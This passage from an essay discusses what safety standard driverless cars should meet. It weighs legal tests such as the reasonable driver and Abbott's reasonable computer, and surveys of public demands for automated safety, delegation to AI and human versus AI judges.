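The German commission would have been more lenient with the company. It compared automated cars to airbags, where a death from a faulty product is a wrong but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to prevent such deaths. On that view, the court examines how careful the engineers were. Under the reasonable driver test, the company may have to pay even if its engineers took every reasonable precaution, because the court examines how the car drove.

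The reasonable driver test is also too easy to pass in one respect. A car whose sensors can detect a cyclist behind a hedge might hit her because of a software fault. If no human driver could have seen her, the car passes the test even though it could have avoided the crash.

### When the machine becomes the standard

In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the law professor Ryan Abbott proposes that courts eventually judge people against computers. At first, where a computer takes over a person's task and does it more safely, courts would judge its mistakes by the standard they apply to people. That standard is more lenient than the usual rule for defective products, and Abbott thinks the change would encourage companies to automate. Once computers are clearly safer and people can practically use them, a person would be negligent if she caused harm that a reasonable computer would have avoided.

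Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles an hour. An alert driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake. The car travels 20 metres in that time, which leaves her too little room to stop, and she hits the child. A computer that reacts in 0.2 seconds would travel less than 3 metres before braking and would stop in time. Under current law, the driver has probably done nothing wrong. Abbott's proposal would hold her to the computer's standard, so she would have to pay damages, and she could meet that standard only by giving up driving. Human driving would still be legal, but insurance for it could become very expensive.

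The law gives some support to the case for delegation, because courts have long expected people to adopt better safety equipment. In 1932, an American appeal court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though radios were not yet standard in the industry. Similarly, if a cheap device would have saved a child, her parents can reasonably ask why the driver did not use it.

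But a radio leaves the captain in command of the tug, while the computer takes the driver's place. Abbott's rule also assumes that avoiding harm should decide who drives. A court that applied it would never have to ask how much freedom, enjoyment or the cost of a new car should count against safety. Letting safety alone decide might be defensible for driving, where the victims are often strangers, but it would be much harder to defend for a grandmother who treats her own cold without asking a medical program. The rule moves from "the machine is safer" to "people must do as well as the machine", and that step needs an argument. Someone would also have to decide which computer counts as reasonable, since last year's cars, as well as people, would soon fail a standard that rose with every new version.

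### How safe people want the cars to be

In surveys, most people want driverless cars to offer much more than a positive balance of risks. Goodall describes a survey by Liu and colleagues of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Each person judged what rate of road deaths would be acceptable for either driverless cars or human drivers, but not both. Half of those asked about human drivers would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, but half of those asked about driverless cars would accept only 0.028, about a seventh as many. Liu and colleagues concluded that driverless cars are tolerable when they are four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly acceptable when they are a hundred times as safe.

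If average drivers have 100 crashes, the rival standards allow roughly these numbers:

| Standard | Crashes allowed |
|---|---|
| Positive balance of risks | Fewer than 100 |
| Goodall's model driver | 67 |
| Tolerable, according to Liu and colleagues | 20 to 25 |
| Broadly acceptable, according to Liu and colleagues | 1 |

The comparison is rough because Goodall's figure includes trivial crashes, while the survey covered only deaths. Goodall also found that the researchers had told respondents that American traffic caused 1.7 deaths per billion kilometres, about a quarter of the official rate. The typical respondent wanted driverless cars to cause 90% fewer deaths than that figure, which would be 98% fewer than the official rate. We don't know whether respondents had an absolute number in mind or a fraction of the number they had just read. They wanted human drivers to improve as well, so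 their answers partly reflect a dislike of road deaths in general.

A demand this strict may also be impossible to verify. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 10.7 billion miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that its rate was below 0.028 deaths per 100 million miles. That is roughly 40 times the distance Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

Small numbers like these are hard to think about, so another researcher, Nees, asked 504 people online how the car should rank among human drivers. Goodall reports that 81% put themselves in the safer half of drivers. If the respondents were typical of drivers, at least 31% of them were wrong. About two-thirds wanted the car to be safer than themselves, and most wanted it among the safest 5%. Goodall points out that these answers are ambiguous. A man at the 40th percentile may believe he is at the 70th and ask for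 a car at the 90th. He may want one of the safest drivers on the road, or only a car 20 points better than himself, which would put it at the 60th.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, trace the extreme demands to two biases. In three studies with 4,566 participants, people distrusted algorithms and believed that they themselves drove better than average. The second bias makes the demands easier to understand. A driver who mistakenly thinks she has half as many crashes as average would reasonably refuse to hand over the driving to a car that is only 20% safer than average.

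British research has produced milder results. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* draws on six workshops in three places, where participants had time to discuss the "careful and competent" standard. Their support for it was moderate, but grew once they understood that it required better driving than the average driver's. They found the phrase rather vague, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving test instead. The department also cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities. Safety was not a priority for many respondents, but a standard higher than careful and competent could have raised support for the cars considerably.

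### Which decisions people would hand over

Driving is only one of the tasks people might delegate. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, listed 100 tasks, from cleaning a house to diagnosing a disease, and asked Americans recruited online how much of each they would give to AI. They could choose no AI, a person leading with help from AI, AI leading with help from a person, or AI alone. The most popular answer was a person leading with help from AI. After averaging the answers, Lubars and Tan found no task for which people preferred AI alone.

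The survey's wording may have encouraged people to prefer keeping the lead. In one version, people imagined doing the task themselves and read the question "what level of AI/machine assistance would you prefer?" In the other, they imagined asking somebody else to do it. Both versions put the person in charge and had the machine assist. Each version had only about five answers per task, and a task with five answers counted as one for AI alone only if at least three people chose full automation. Respondents disagreed a good deal, including about whether to use AI to clean a house or to break up with a partner. The survey is good evidence that people in 2019 liked to keep the lead, but it doesn't reliably show what they wanted for any one task.

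Lubars and Tan found that people were more willing to delegate when they trusted the machine's ability and thought it would act in their interests. They had also expected the risk of a task to matter, but found no statistically significant link. Each person rated only one task, and nobody saw the same task in both a safe and a dangerous version, so this result does not show that people ignore danger. Wanting explanations was not strongly linked to keeping control either.

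Explanations may matter more to people when the decision is about them. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The groups discussed AI for diagnosing strokes, screening job applicants, scoring credit and enforcing the law, and chose between systems that were more accurate and systems that offered more explanation, appeal or oversight. They thought AI did mechanical tasks well but could not make morally complex judgements. They also valued "negotiability", the paper's term for the ability to go beyond the formal criteria. A woman whose late payments all date from the month her husband died would want to tell somebody at the bank, and a more accurate credit score would not give her that chance. The paper also describes earlier British citizens' juries, in which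 people put accuracy above explanation in healthcare but not in the other situations they discussed.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Daniel Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports experiments in which people thought legal proceedings before a human judge were fairer than the same proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could understand. This suggests that people want a human judge partly because they want a chance to speak and a comprehensible answer, which a court could provide or refuse with either kind of judge. The result doesn't show that an AI judge would be fair, because a hearing might raise the fairness ratings just as much even if it had no effect on the program's decision.

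### Whether people are wrong to ask more of machines

People judge machines differently, but not always more harshly. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) described dozens of incidents to 5,904 Americans, randomly assigning them to read that either a person or a machine was responsible. Participants judged people largely by their intentions and machines by the outcome. They were therefore quicker to excuse a person than a machine for an accident that injured someone. But they judged a person more severely for a biased hiring decision, since a person may have meant it.

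The decision about which driver to license should depend on outcomes, because a child in the road is hurt just as badly by a driver who meant no harm. The odd part of this pattern is therefore the leniency towards people. Still, it could be reasonable to demand that a machine be several times as safe as a person if there are good reasons for it, and one can estimate how much extra safety those reasons justify.

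Suppose a city wants its cars to match Goodall's model driver, who has two-thirds of the average number of crashes. The cars must then be 1.5 times as safe as the average driver. If the only record contains 20 crashes, the true crash rate could plausibly be 1.45 times the observed one, at 95% confidence, so the cars' record has to be about 2.2 times as safe as the average driver's (1.5 × 1.45). To justify the factor of four that people in Tianjin called tolerable, the city would also have to allow for common-cause failures about as large as all other expected harm. That is cautious, but not absurd for a new technology. A factor of a hundred would require an allowance about 45 times as large as the ordinary harm, and it is hard to think of evidence that would support this.

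Part of this margin should shrink as the cars build up a record. With 2,000 crashes instead of 20, the allowance for chance falls from 45% to about 4%. The allowance for common-cause failure should fall more slowly, because years without a disaster are weak evidence that none will come. We can tell caution from prejudice against machines by whether the margin a person demands shrinks as the evidence improves. The German commission mentions electronic lifts, which people feared at first and now use without worry.

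Missing accountability is also a serious objection, and extra safety does not answer it. If nobody has to compensate the boy by the ice-cream van, it does not help his family that such crashes are ten times rarer. The remedy is a rule about who pays and who must explain what happened. The German commission wanted accountability to move from the driver to manufacturers, operators and the authorities that make the rules. Hidalgo and colleagues found that the public already thinks similarly. In their scenarios, people placed responsibility higher up the chain of command when work was handed to AI.

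### What a survey can establish

Hidalgo and colleagues stress that their book is about how people do judge machines, not how they should. If 90% of a country wanted driverless cars to be a hundred times as safe as human drivers, that would not make a lower standard wrong, particularly if many of them had misjudged their own driving or read a false death rate. When an opinion depends on a factual mistake, it is sensible to correct the mistake and ask again. The British workshops came closer to doing this than a questionnaire does.

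Opinions can also be unstable. In an earlier experiment, people blamed a repairman for diverting a runaway train towards one miner to save four, but blamed a robot for not diverting it. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same questions and 200 new participants, the difference was slight and not statistically significant. A government rule based on the original result would have had little evidence behind it.

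Surveys can still supply facts that matter to the decision. A safe car saves no one if nobody will ride in it, so a city needs to know what would persuade people to use it. If defendants feel humiliated when a program sentences them, that is a harm, and only they can report it. The public should also help settle questions of value. Engineers can work out how many injuries a lower speed would prevent, but they have no special authority over how much extra travel time that is worth, and the people who use the street have a strong claim to be asked.

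It matters whom researchers survey, because passengers gain the time and convenience of a driverless taxi, while the pedestrians and cyclists around it bear some of the risk without having chosen it. People who have downloaded a taxi app might consider the present level of safety acceptable, but a survey of them could leave out an eighty-year-old man who walks across the taxi's route every morning.
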